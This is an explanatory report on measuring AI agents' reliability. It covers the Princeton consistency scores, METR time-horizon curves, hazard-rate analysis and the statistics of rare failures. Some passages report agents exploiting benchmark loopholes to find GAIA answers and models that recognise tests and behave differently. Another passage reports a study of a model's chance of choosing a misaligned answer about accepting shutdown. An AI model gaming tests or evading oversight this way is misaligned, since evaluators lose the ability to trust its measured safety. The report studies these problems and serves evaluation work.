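Agents handled tool faults better than reworded tasks. Eight of the 15 agents on the leaderboard scored 1.00 for fault robustness, while scores for rewording ranged from 0.76 to 0.96. Several models lost a lot of accuracy when GAIA tasks were reworded, but most of the leading models lost little on τ-bench. The researchers point out that an airline request on τ-bench leads to only a few valid actions however the customer phrases it, while a small misreading on GAIA can start an entirely different web search.

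This comparison is weaker than it looks. The researchers meant to inject a fault into a fifth of tool calls. In their published pseudocode, though, the program that injects the fault also retries the call up to three times, with recovery chances of 30, 50 and 70 per cent. All three retries fail about one time in ten (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so if the experiments followed that code, only about 2 per cent of calls returned a fault to the agent. The rewording test may have been too harsh. The researchers told GPT-4o to keep every detail of a task and filtered out very short outputs, but the study describes no other check for missing details, so agents may have lost marks for information that was missing from the reworded version.

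Calibration improved noticeably, most of all in Claude models, though agents remained badly overconfident on τ-bench. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Even on τ-bench, most models' confidence was no better than chance for deciding which tasks to leave to a person, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. This is a serious obstacle to giving such agents partial authority, because a company can't use the agents' confidence to decide when a person should step in.

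The newest models broke far fewer rules, and most breaches were of low or moderate severity. The most common breach was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

### Errors in the tests themselves

The first public version of the study contained a mistake in its formula for outcome consistency. The formula divided the estimated variation in an agent's results across runs by the largest variation possible at that success rate, then subtracted the ratio from 1. The estimate used a standard correction for small samples, which multiplies the variation by K/(K − 1), where K is the number of runs. With five runs, every task with mixed results therefore had a ratio of 1.25 and a score of −0.25, which the program rounded up to zero. An agent that succeeded four times out of five got the same score as one that succeeded three times. Four readers independently spotted the mistake, and the researchers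 replaced the formula with (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate, which gives these agents 0.36 and 0.04.

The new formula still scores agents too high when the number of runs is small. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each task should score 0. Over five runs, however, it will sometimes succeed every time or fail every time by luck, and its average score will be 0.2. The researchers chose to describe the runs they observed, so their scores do not estimate how an agent would behave over thousands of runs.

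They also found three ways agents could get GAIA's answers. Agents could open a file that contained the correct answer beside the task. Other folder names revealed that the task came from GAIA, which could help an agent look it up. Some agents went straight to websites that held copies of the answers. The researchers removed the answers and those folder names, and blocked the common websites.

Other flaws lowered scores. The agents failed every task involving an Excel spreadsheet because the program connecting them to their tools lacked a component for opening one. Readers could easily have mistaken this for a weakness of the models. After making the corrections and adding the newer models, the researchers still found that reliability lagged behind accuracy.

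The faulty τ-bench tasks show how an error in a benchmark can be mistaken for an error by the agent. Accuracy was higher on the 26 sound tasks than on all 50, and predictability and safety were higher for almost every agent. An agent that solves a task correctly with high confidence will look overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Consistency and robustness did not reliably improve, so bad tasks distort some measures more than others. Errors in the answer key matter more as agents improve. If one in a hundred answers in the key is wrong, an agent that is right 99.9 per cent of the time will seem to fail about ten times more often than it does.

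### How far the results reach

Two benchmarks are a narrow sample of what agents do, and each of the 26 airline tasks accounts for almost 4 percentage points of accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues used only one scaffold (the program that gives a model tools and carries out its actions) per benchmark, and a different one could change the results considerably. Setting the temperature to zero may have made the agents look more consistent than they would be in normal use. The safety scores depend on GPT-4o's judgement, which can be wrong.

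According to a review of the preprint on PREreview, a site for open reviews of research, the overall score gives equal weight to qualities that matter more in some jobs than in others. It may also count the same quality twice if, for example, consistent agents also tend to be well calibrated. If an agent is always fully confident, its Brier score equals its accuracy, because each success scores 1 and each failure scores 0. Part of the reliability score for overconfident agents therefore measures accuracy.

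Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) warn in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that rankings of agents can change with the choice of tasks or judge, and that changing the prompt, model or tools may invalidate earlier results. They would also measure things the Princeton scores omit, including how quickly people can detect a failure and whether they can reverse it. For an expenses agent, detection and reversal could matter as much as consistency, since a company can recover an overpayment that it notices in time. They also count it as a success when an agent that lacks the information to act stops and asks a person. A benchmark that records only task completion would mark this as a failure.

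The study compared only general models and included no narrow system built for a single job. It can show that general agents are inconsistent, but not that a narrow system would do the same tasks more consistently.

### Does enough capability make the measures redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that two agents with the same accuracy can differ in ways that matter to users. Shapira's side could object that these differences will not matter once models are accurate enough. Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that never fails is consistent and can safely express full confidence every time. But they reply that the objection holds only close to perfect accuracy, which current agents are far from reaching. They also expect researchers to keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve.

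The objection becomes strong at high accuracy. By their own formula, an agent that succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time cannot score below 0.996 for outcome consistency, however its failures are spread, so measuring consistency would add almost nothing. It would still matter how severe the remaining failures were and whether there was any warning of them.

In *New Paper*, a post about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say that unattended, high-stakes work needs 99.9 to 99.999 per cent accuracy before reliability stops being a separate concern. They doubt that agents built on language models are on course for this. They acknowledge that extending their trend in a straight line would bring agents to perfect reliability within about three years, but they don't believe that forecast because they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be about as hard as the one before. They have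 no evidence for this expectation and say that time will tell.

Later studies give Shapira's side some support. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) ran two models, which it calls Luna and Sol, three times each on problems that required finding the root cause of a fault. The share of problems solved at least once was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher with Sol, the stronger model, but the share solved on some runs and failed on others fell from 32–36 per cent with Luna to 7–8 per cent with Sol. The study concludes that a stronger model "mainly buys reliability". It covers one narrow kind of task with three runs per model, so it does not overturn the Princeton result, but it shows that greater capability can bring much greater consistency. In the test of business workflows, too, the more accurate model had a much larger lead when models had to succeed twenty times in a row.

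Differences between the benchmarks may explain part of the disagreement. The Princeton agents made most of their progress on τ-bench, which limits the actions an agent can take, and least on GAIA, which lets an agent search anywhere on the web. If that pattern holds, agents may be trusted with authority over well-defined office work long before they can be trusted with any goal a user might set.

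Researchers do not yet agree on what to measure. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that ten models rank differently on capability and on reliability, but by reliability it means the success rate on very long tasks, not whether a model gives the same result twice. In Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (March 2026), five researchers urged the US government to develop standard tests and check the quality of benchmarks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, also found that evaluations of agents' reliability were limited and lacked standards. It judged that AI systems had generally become more reliable since January 2025, but that no combination of methods yet ensured the high reliability that critical uses require.

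The Princeton scores cannot be converted into the kind of failure rate that aviation regulators use, such as dangerous failures per hour. A reliability score of 0.87, for example, does not mean that the agent works 87 per cent of the time. Rabanser and colleagues explain that calculating a failure rate requires an agreed definition of failure, a known mix of tasks and fixed operating conditions, and that general-purpose agents have none of these. A company that gives an agent one defined job could supply all three and measure the rate for that job.

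## What do success rates on long tasks say about rare failures?

METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests AI models, measures something closer to a failure rate than the Princeton scores are. It estimates how an agent's chance of success falls as its tasks get longer. If the same relationship held for easy tasks, a company could use it to estimate how often an agent would fail at short, routine work. However, METR is struggling to make tests that keep up with the models. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities…* that the skills models need for AI research were growing quickly and had become harder to measure.

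### How METR estimates a time horizon

An agent's time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed at a given rate, such as 50 per cent. Task length is the time a human expert would need, so it measures difficulty rather than how long the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

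Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt them, and averages the times of those who succeed. Each agent attempts every task six times. In January 2026 METR enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228, of which 31 take people eight hours or more. Only 5 of those 31 times were measured from people's attempts, and METR estimated the rest.

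METR then fits a curve to each agent's results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/T)^b)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, T is the 50 per cent horizon (the task length at which p is one half), and b sets how steeply p falls as t increases. Statisticians call this a log-logistic curve.

In January METR put the 50 per cent horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729, and that of the original GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes. It found that horizons had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. (METR corrected a mistake in its fitting method that March, so these figures are approximate.)

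Estimates for newer models are much less certain, because those models complete most of the tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

### Why the 80 per cent horizon is so much shorter

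*Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, in The Decoder, reports that METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5's 50 per cent horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, then a record. Its 80 per cent horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as older models'.

The 50 and 80 per cent horizons are far apart because success falls gradually as tasks get longer. In METR's formula, a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time when (t/T)^b equals one quarter, where t is the task's length and T is the 50 per cent horizon. If b is 1, the 80 per cent horizon is a quarter of the 50 per cent one. The curve for Opus 4.5 was flatter, with b at about 0.6, so its 80 per cent horizon was less than a tenth of its 50 per cent one. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph requiring only 50 per cent success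 does not address reliability at all.

A model may succeed consistently on some tasks at its 50 per cent horizon and fail consistently on others of the same length. METR reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### A constant chance of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to get from 50 per cent to stricter thresholds in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He used survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. Its central concept is the hazard rate, which is the chance of failing in the next moment, given no failure so far. Ord supposed that an agent's hazard rate was the same throughout a task, with time measured in the minutes a person would need. Success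 would then follow this formula:

p = 0.5^(t/T)

The 50 per cent horizon, T, is now like the half-life of a radioactive material. An agent with a 50 per cent chance of completing a one-hour task has a 25 per cent chance at two hours and 12.5 per cent at three. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success.

Ord suggested that long tasks consist of many steps, and that failing any one of them fails the task. The chances of passing each step then multiply, as they do in a circuit of a thousand unreliable parts, which is almost useless for the same reason. If this model is right, agents are probably poor at recovering from their own mistakes, which would support the engineer who argued with Shapira. Ord also found that people's success rate fell more slowly on long tasks than it would if the risk of failure stayed constant throughout a task, perhaps because people were better at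 correcting earlier errors.

The horizon for any success rate p is T × ln(p)/ln(0.5), where T is the 50 per cent horizon and ln is the natural logarithm. For 99 per cent, the ratio of logarithms is 0.0145, or about one seventieth, so an agent with a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours would have a 99 per cent horizon of about 14 minutes.

### A chance of failure that falls

Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data in January 2026 and let the hazard rate change during a task. He used the Weibull distribution, which engineers also use to model how equipment wears out. In terms of the 50 per cent horizon, its formula is:

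p = 0.5^((t/T)^k)

The new number, k, is called the shape. If k is 1, the hazard is constant and the formula is the same as Ord's. If k is above 1, the hazard rises, as it does for a car part that wears out. If k is below 1, the hazard falls, so an agent that has got through the early part of a task is less likely to fail in the next minute than it was in the first.

Hamilton found a shape below 1 for every model. The leading models had shapes between 0.6 and 0.9, compared with about 0.37 for the people METR had timed. Newer models failed less often overall, but he found no clear sign that larger or better models had a lower shape. In February 2026 Ord accepted the result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, mainly because the shape was below 1 for every model. He gave about 0.6 as the typical shape for AI agents.

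A falling hazard improves the forecast for very long tasks but worsens it for short ones. If two agents have the same 50 per cent horizon, T, the one with the lower shape, k, is more likely to fail early, so it fails more often on short tasks. The 99 per cent horizon becomes T multiplied by 0.0145^(1/k). With a shape of 0.6, the multiplier is about 0.00086, so the agent with the 16-hour horizon can do only tasks of up to about 50 seconds with 99 per cent reliability.

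The table compares four possible curves for that agent. The first is METR's, with b set to 1.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | 99.9% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-logistic, b = 1 | 4 hours | 10 minutes | 58 seconds |
| Constant hazard | 5 hours 9 minutes | 14 minutes | 83 seconds |
| Weibull, k = 0.9 | 4 hours 33 minutes | 9 minutes | 40 seconds |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 2 hours 25 minutes | 50 seconds | 1 second |

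Suppose these curves applied to expense claims that each take a clerk one minute. Out of 1,000 claims a day, the agent would get fewer than one wrong on average with a constant hazard, and about 11 with a Weibull shape of 0.6. A company might accept the first error rate but not the second, although the agent has the same 16-hour horizon in both cases.

### What the falling hazard might mean

Hamilton interprets the falling hazard as a sign that agents overcome problems as they work. If so, this would be evidence for Shapira's view that general systems would correct themselves. But METR's data contain only the final result of each attempt and the time a person would need, not when the agent went wrong. So Hamilton inferred the hazard by comparing short tasks with long ones, which differ in more than length.

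Ord pointed out in 2025 that mixing easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent always succeeds at half the tasks, whatever their length, and has a half-life of one hour on the others. Overall, it succeeds at 75 per cent of one-hour tasks and 62.5 per cent of two-hour tasks. With a constant hazard, it would succeed at only 56 per cent of the two-hour tasks. The hazard therefore appears to fall, although the agent never corrects a mistake and its hazard on each task never changes. GPT-5 always solved a third of METR's tasks and never solved another third, which suggests that the tasks are mixed in roughly this way.

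The Weibull curve also gives a strange result for people. Ord read their 50 per cent horizon from METR's graph as about an hour and a half. With a shape of 0.37, their 99 per cent horizon would be about 0.06 seconds. People do many longer tasks correctly more than 99 times in 100, so the curve must be badly wrong for people on very short tasks. It may be wrong there for AI agents too, so the 50-second figure is better treated as a warning about extrapolation than as an estimate of what an agent can do.

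### Why the data cannot settle it

Hamilton compared the Weibull curve with METR's log-logistic one, using a standard score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra complexity. Each curve scored better for seven of the 14 models, and a combined analysis slightly favoured the log-logistic. The curves are nearly identical where agents succeed between 20 and 80 per cent of the time, where the data are most informative, but differ at very high and very low success rates.

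Ord reports that the Weibull's 99 per cent horizon is a twentieth as long as the log-logistic's. Even two curves that agree at both 50 and 80 per cent can differ at higher success rates. If both have horizons of 16 hours at 50 per cent and 2 hours 25 minutes at 80 per cent, the 99 per cent horizon is 50 seconds under the Weibull and 110 seconds under the log-logistic. At 99.9 per cent, the log-logistic's horizon is more than four times as long as the Weibull's. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible in advance, but he concludes that 99 per cent horizons are "deeply uncertain".

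More data on easy tasks would help, but Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart at failure rates of around 0.01 per cent would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, ideally independent of one another. At that rate, 10,000 tasks produce one failure on average, and one or two failures are too few to distinguish similar rates. Running METR's 228 tasks a hundred times each would not provide enough independent evidence, because an agent that misunderstands a task tends to misunderstand it again. Testing an agent directly for rare failures is limited by the same shortage of evidence.

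METR gives similar reasons for not publishing a 99 per cent horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and human times harder to measure. A few broken tasks could also distort the result. When METR revised its original 170 tasks, it removed 15 and changed the definitions of 40 others, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was faulty or an agent could easily cheat.

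The early results don't help much either. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reported in March 2025 that models of the time had almost 100 per cent success on tasks that took people less than four minutes. Someone deciding whether to give an agent authority needs to know whether "almost" means 98 per cent or 99.99 per cent.

### How long the gap might last

METR expects horizons at stricter success rates to grow at a similar pace, because the trends at 50 and 80 per cent are very similar. If that is right, the 99 per cent horizon will eventually reach any length that the 50 per cent horizon has reached, but it is unclear how much later.

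If the hazard is constant, the 50 per cent horizon is about 69 times the 99 per cent horizon, a gap of about six doublings. At METR's rate of one doubling every 131 days, the 99 per cent horizon would reach today's 50 per cent horizon in a little over two years. With a Weibull shape of 0.6, the gap is about ten doublings, which would take more than three and a half years. Ord assumed a constant hazard and the older doubling time of seven months, and calculated about four years. He added that each further tenfold cut in failures would take about two more years.

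These delays are short enough to support Shapira's view that unreliability is temporary. But they assume that the doubling will continue and that the curve will keep its shape as models improve, and nobody has tested either assumption at a 99 per cent success rate. If future agents became more like the people in Hamilton's analysis, with a lower shape parameter, they would do better on long projects but could still lag on the short, routine decisions that companies are most likely to hand over.

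### From the benchmark to work inside companies

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. METR says they are self-contained and have clear criteria that a program can check. It also says that agents did worse on messier tasks. Performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences from real work: its tasks involve no other agents, few require careful use of limited resources, and very few are "punishing". The last difference is especially important for positions of authority, because a wrong bank transfer is much harder to undo than a wrong line of code in a test. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, adds that at work it is sometimes unclear what needs doing, and people may disagree afterwards about whether someone did it well.

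OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In a November update, OpenAI estimated how often agents completed tasks from its own research without help. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

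These figures don't fit a constant hazard. Tasks in the second group are twice as long as those in the first, so their success rate would be roughly the square of the first group's if the hazard were constant. That would be 5 per cent in March and 21 per cent in October, but OpenAI estimated 13 and 35 per cent. The pattern resembles a Weibull curve with a shape parameter of about 0.45, though this is a rough calculation from two broad groups. The same pattern would appear if researchers gave agents only the long tasks they thought agents could manage.

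In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do. He puts the 80 per cent horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he allowed for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools. Estimates based on METR's benchmark were 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure and 41 times longer than the Google one. He also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

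Part of the gap comes from measuring task length differently. METR's times are those of a skilled person who is new to the project, such as a freelance contractor, and someone who already knows the work may be much faster. Naam acknowledges that METR knew this and that the difference could be as much as tenfold. A tenfold correction would reduce his 33-fold gap at OpenAI to about threefold, and the messiness of real work could plausibly account for the rest. Naam also estimated the benchmark figures from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score that combines many benchmarks, because METR had not measured the models directly. On METR's chart, Claude Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026, has an 80 per cent horizon of 4 hours, which is 15 times his OpenAI figure.

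This reply explains the size of the gap better than it explains the slow growth. If both horizons grew at METR's rate, a fixed 33-fold gap would be about five doublings, so real work would lag the benchmark by less than two years. If the horizon on real work grows more slowly, the delay could be far longer. Naam's evidence for slower growth covers only a few months, during which researchers could change what they delegated. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial…* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that such changes might explain part of the improvement. They could also hide improvement, if researchers gave agents harder work as their trust grew. Giving successive models the same sample of real tasks, with the same people judging the results, would separate improvement in the agents from changes in the work they were given.

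Success depended at least as much on the kind of work as on its length. In November OpenAI estimated that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69 per cent for communication and 58 per cent for analysis. It also reports that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct. OpenAI's researchers can still benefit from such an agent because they check its work, but an agent with authority would act on its mistakes before anyone had checked for them.

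## Can testing before deployment show that serious failures are rare enough?

Before a company gives an agent authority, it needs to know that serious mistakes will be rare. The obvious way to find out is to test the agent and count its mistakes. A short calculation shows how much testing this takes.

### The rule of three

Suppose an agent has the same chance, p, of making a serious error on every decision, and the decisions are independent. Its chance of making n decisions without a serious error is (1 − p)ⁿ. If this is below 5 per cent for some value of p, an agent with that error rate would almost certainly have slipped during the test. A tester who has seen no errors can therefore rule out that value with 95 per cent confidence. The borderline case is (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

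p ≈ 3/n

If a system makes 1,000 decisions without a serious error, its true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. By the same rule, showing that a system meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

An expenses agent can have a much looser target. If the company will tolerate one serious error in 100,000 decisions, the agent must make 300,000 decisions without a serious error. At 1,000 claims a day, that takes 300 days. Someone must also check each decision, which at a minute per claim would take one clerk about three years.

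Good agents will often fail such a test. An agent with half the tolerable error rate would make 1.5 serious errors on average in 300,000 decisions, and have only a 22 per cent chance of making none. Even an agent with a tenth of the tolerable rate would fail about one time in four. A single error doesn't prove that an agent is unfit, but the company would then need about 474,000 decisions in total, with no further errors, to reach the same conclusion.

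### Why safety engineers stopped relying on tests alone

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered aircraft software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for a single failure, and testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years. One failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

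Butler and Finelli also considered a common shortcut, in which programmers fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experimental program, such fixes had cut the failure rate from 98 per cent of inputs to less than 0.1 per cent. Extending the trend, they found that the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aviation target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

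Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) explains why progress from testing slows down so much. Testing first finds the bugs that cause frequent failures, and the bugs that remain after those are fixed cause failures less often. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. In tests of a military-style command and control system, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time between failures less than quadrupled.

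Littlewood and Strigini also calculated that if a tester starts with no opinion about the failure rate and the software runs for 1,000 hours without failing, there is an even chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failing. For an even chance of a billion hours without failure, the tester must first see it run for a billion hours without failing. They did not think the aviation target was absurd, because even if a system just meets it, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10 per cent chance of one such failure over 30 years.

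Cars have a less demanding target, but showing that they meet it would still take years. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, compared driverless cars with the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that they were no deadlier than this, the cars would have to cover 275 million miles without killing anyone. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Measuring their death rate to within 20 per cent would take the same fleet about 400 years and 8.8 billion miles, because it requires around 96 deaths, and safer cars would need even longer to reach that number.

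Crashes are far more frequent than deaths, and Kalra and Paddock calculated that a few million miles would be enough to compare crash rates. Peter Bishop, a software safety specialist, discussed their
 work in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?* (2016), a message to an engineers' mailing list. He argued that crashes might also be the better measure, because driverless cars will still have the seat belts and airbags that stop crashes from becoming fatal.

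The expenses company could use the same shortcut. If one wrong approval in 100 is serious, the company can meet its target by showing that wrong approvals of any kind occur no more than once in 1,000 decisions. That takes 3,000 decisions with no wrong approvals, instead of 300,000 with no serious ones. But the shortcut depends on the ratio of serious to minor mistakes, which may be different for an AI than for a person. An agent that rarely made small mistakes but occasionally approved a huge payment in error would score well on this measure.

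### What engineers do instead

Engineers supplement testing with evidence about how a system was designed and built. They favour simple designs that differ as little as possible from ones that have already worked, and they keep safety-critical parts separate from the rest. This evidence is useful, but Littlewood and Strigini show that it can support only modest claims. If all n of a company's earlier products met their target, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next product still has a one-in-twelve chance of missing its target. Even this estimate assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

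Engineers can use Bayesian statistics to combine such evidence with test results. They start with a range of plausible failure rates, weighted by how likely they consider each one, and adjust the weights as results come in. In the simplest method, earlier evidence counts as a number of clean decisions already seen. Suppose an older version of the expenses agent made 200,000 clean decisions, and the company thinks each should count as half a clean decision by the new version. The new version then needs 200,000 more clean decisions instead of 300,000. This figure depends heavily on the discount of one half, which is a judgement.

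Confidence that a system meets a very strict target depends almost entirely on judgement. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, someone wants an even chance that software will run for a million hours without failing, but will test it for only 1,000 hours. That person essentially has to believe the claim before the test begins, but such beliefs have a poor record. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (2025), Strigini says that companies use expensive analyses to argue that accidents are improbable enough, and that these analyses are often wrong.

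Some engineers think their profession has become too pessimistic about measuring software reliability. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify it in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Standards are unlikely to require quantification because it isn't always practical, so companies that only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

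Another answer is to design systems so that they don't need extremely reliable software. Littlewood and Strigini cite a British guideline for nuclear plants, under which nobody could assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. If a plant needed more protection than that, something other than the software had to provide it. Supporting a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, which is feasible for many systems.

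A company can also limit how much an agent does at first. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, if an agent has made 300,000 decisions without a serious error and the company knows nothing else about it, there is a 95 per cent chance that the next 16,000 or so will be clean too. The company can let it make those, then extend its authority a little further. The chance of a serious error somewhere in the next 300,000 decisions is still one half, but starting small means that the error does less harm and fewer copies of the agent make it. This is a sensible way to introduce an agent whose mistakes the company can tolerate, but it is much less reassuring if the first serious error could be a bus crash.

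### What is harder with a general system

All these calculations assume that the test cases come from the same mix of situations as the agent's later work. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that engineers had no way to predict its reliability at one site from results at the other.

The difference can be large. Suppose the expenses agent wrongly approves any receipt with a certain kind of forged tax stamp, and one claim in a million had such a stamp when the company collected its test cases. A test of 300,000 claims would probably contain none, so the agent could get a perfect score. If fraudsters then discover the weakness and put the stamp on one claim in 1,000, the agent will make serious errors at 100 times the rate the company was willing to tolerate.

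Narrow systems have this problem too, but their makers can at least describe the job and collect examples of it. For an AI that accepts any goal, nobody has an agreed list of goals or data on how often people will ask for each one, so testers can't take a random sample. A million trials without a failure would support a claim only about the mix of goals in those trials, and users might ask for something else the next day.

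A company that uses a general model only to approve expenses largely avoids this problem, because it can test the model on a sample of its own claims. But the inputs are rarely fully restricted, since a claim form may have a comments box where an employee can write anything.

Updates cause a different problem, because a fix can introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini argue that the potential harm from a bad fix has no upper limit, and that engineers can become confident in a fix only by running the software for a long time afterwards. They also cite evidence that some large systems eventually reach a point where another fix is as likely to make things worse as better. In an ordinary program, engineers can at least see which lines changed. Retraining a language model may change a great many of its weights at once, and its behaviour may shift on tasks the developer never meant to affect.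 If a developer needs 300 days to test each version and produces a new one every six months, it will never finish testing one before the next appears.

The company can keep the old version, or run the new version on its 300,000 test claims overnight. Rerunning the claims helps a great deal, unless the developers have used them to improve the agent. Once they have corrected the mistakes those claims revealed, a clean result is much weaker evidence of how the agent will handle claims it has never seen.

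Models also now more often distinguish between tests and real use, and exploit loopholes in tests, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The report concludes that developers could miss dangerous capabilities before release.

This undermines the rule of three, and more testing can't fix it, because the rule assumes that the chance of failure is the same during the test as after it. If an agent is more careful whenever a task looks artificial, we may learn no more about its ordinary work from 300 million clean trials than from 300,000. A company can make the test harder to recognize by giving the agent real claims that its clerks are also handling, then comparing their decisions before any money is paid. That should work well for ordinary mistakes, but less well against an agent with aims of its own, which might notice that its decisions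 have no effect.

### Predicting failures that the tests did not find

Test results may contain signs of a serious failure even if it is too rare to appear in the test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, looked for such signs by estimating the chance that a model would give a harmful answer to each query, rather than recording only whether it gave one. A model may refuse a request every time in a small test and still have a tiny chance of complying. The researchers calculated some of these chances from the probabilities the model gave to each word, and estimated others by asking the same question hundreds of times.

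They then looked at how the highest chance rises as the number of queries grows. Suppose the riskiest of 100 expense claims has a one-in-a-million chance of fooling the agent, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a chance of one in 10,000. These chances are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, so the exponent has shrunk by a third. The method assumes that it shrinks by another third with every further tenfold increase in claims. It therefore predicts a chance of about one in 460 for the riskiest of 10,000 claims, and about one in 60 for the riskiest of 100,000.

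Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 queries for each. When they used 900 queries to predict the highest chance of a dangerous answer to any one of 90,000 queries, their predictions were within a factor of ten 86 per cent of the time. Over a wider range of test sizes, this fell to 72 per cent, and the average error was a factor of about 50. Their method underestimated the danger in 34 per cent of cases, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries did so in 72 per cent.

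Jones and colleagues also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 sets of background instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions, such as whether to accept a change that would temporarily shut it down. They predicted its highest chance of choosing the misaligned answer with an average error of 0.05. They caution that a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does in a more open-ended situation.

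Jones and colleagues' forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many queries as their tests did, whereas popular models answer billions of queries a day. They expect the method to extend further, but checking this would be extremely expensive. Each forecast relies on only the ten riskiest queries, so an unlucky sample can distort it. The method also assumes that test queries and real ones come from the same source, so it does not solve the problem that real inputs are open-ended. They suggest running it continuously on real queries after release, when a rise in the highest risk observed could serve as an early warning.

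In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate much smaller probabilities. They studied how often three tiny language models would each produce a particular word or word fragment when given random text of a specified kind. They ran each model about four billion times to find the true probabilities, then tested methods for estimating those between one in 100,000 and one in a billion from only 65,536 runs.

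One approach, importance sampling, searches for inputs that produce the rare output and then corrects for how unlikely those inputs are. The other approach extrapolates to the rare case from the numbers inside the model on ordinary inputs, so it doesn't have to find an example. Both did better than random testing, and importance sampling generally did best. But importance sampling can fail when examples are hard to find, which is when developers would need it most.

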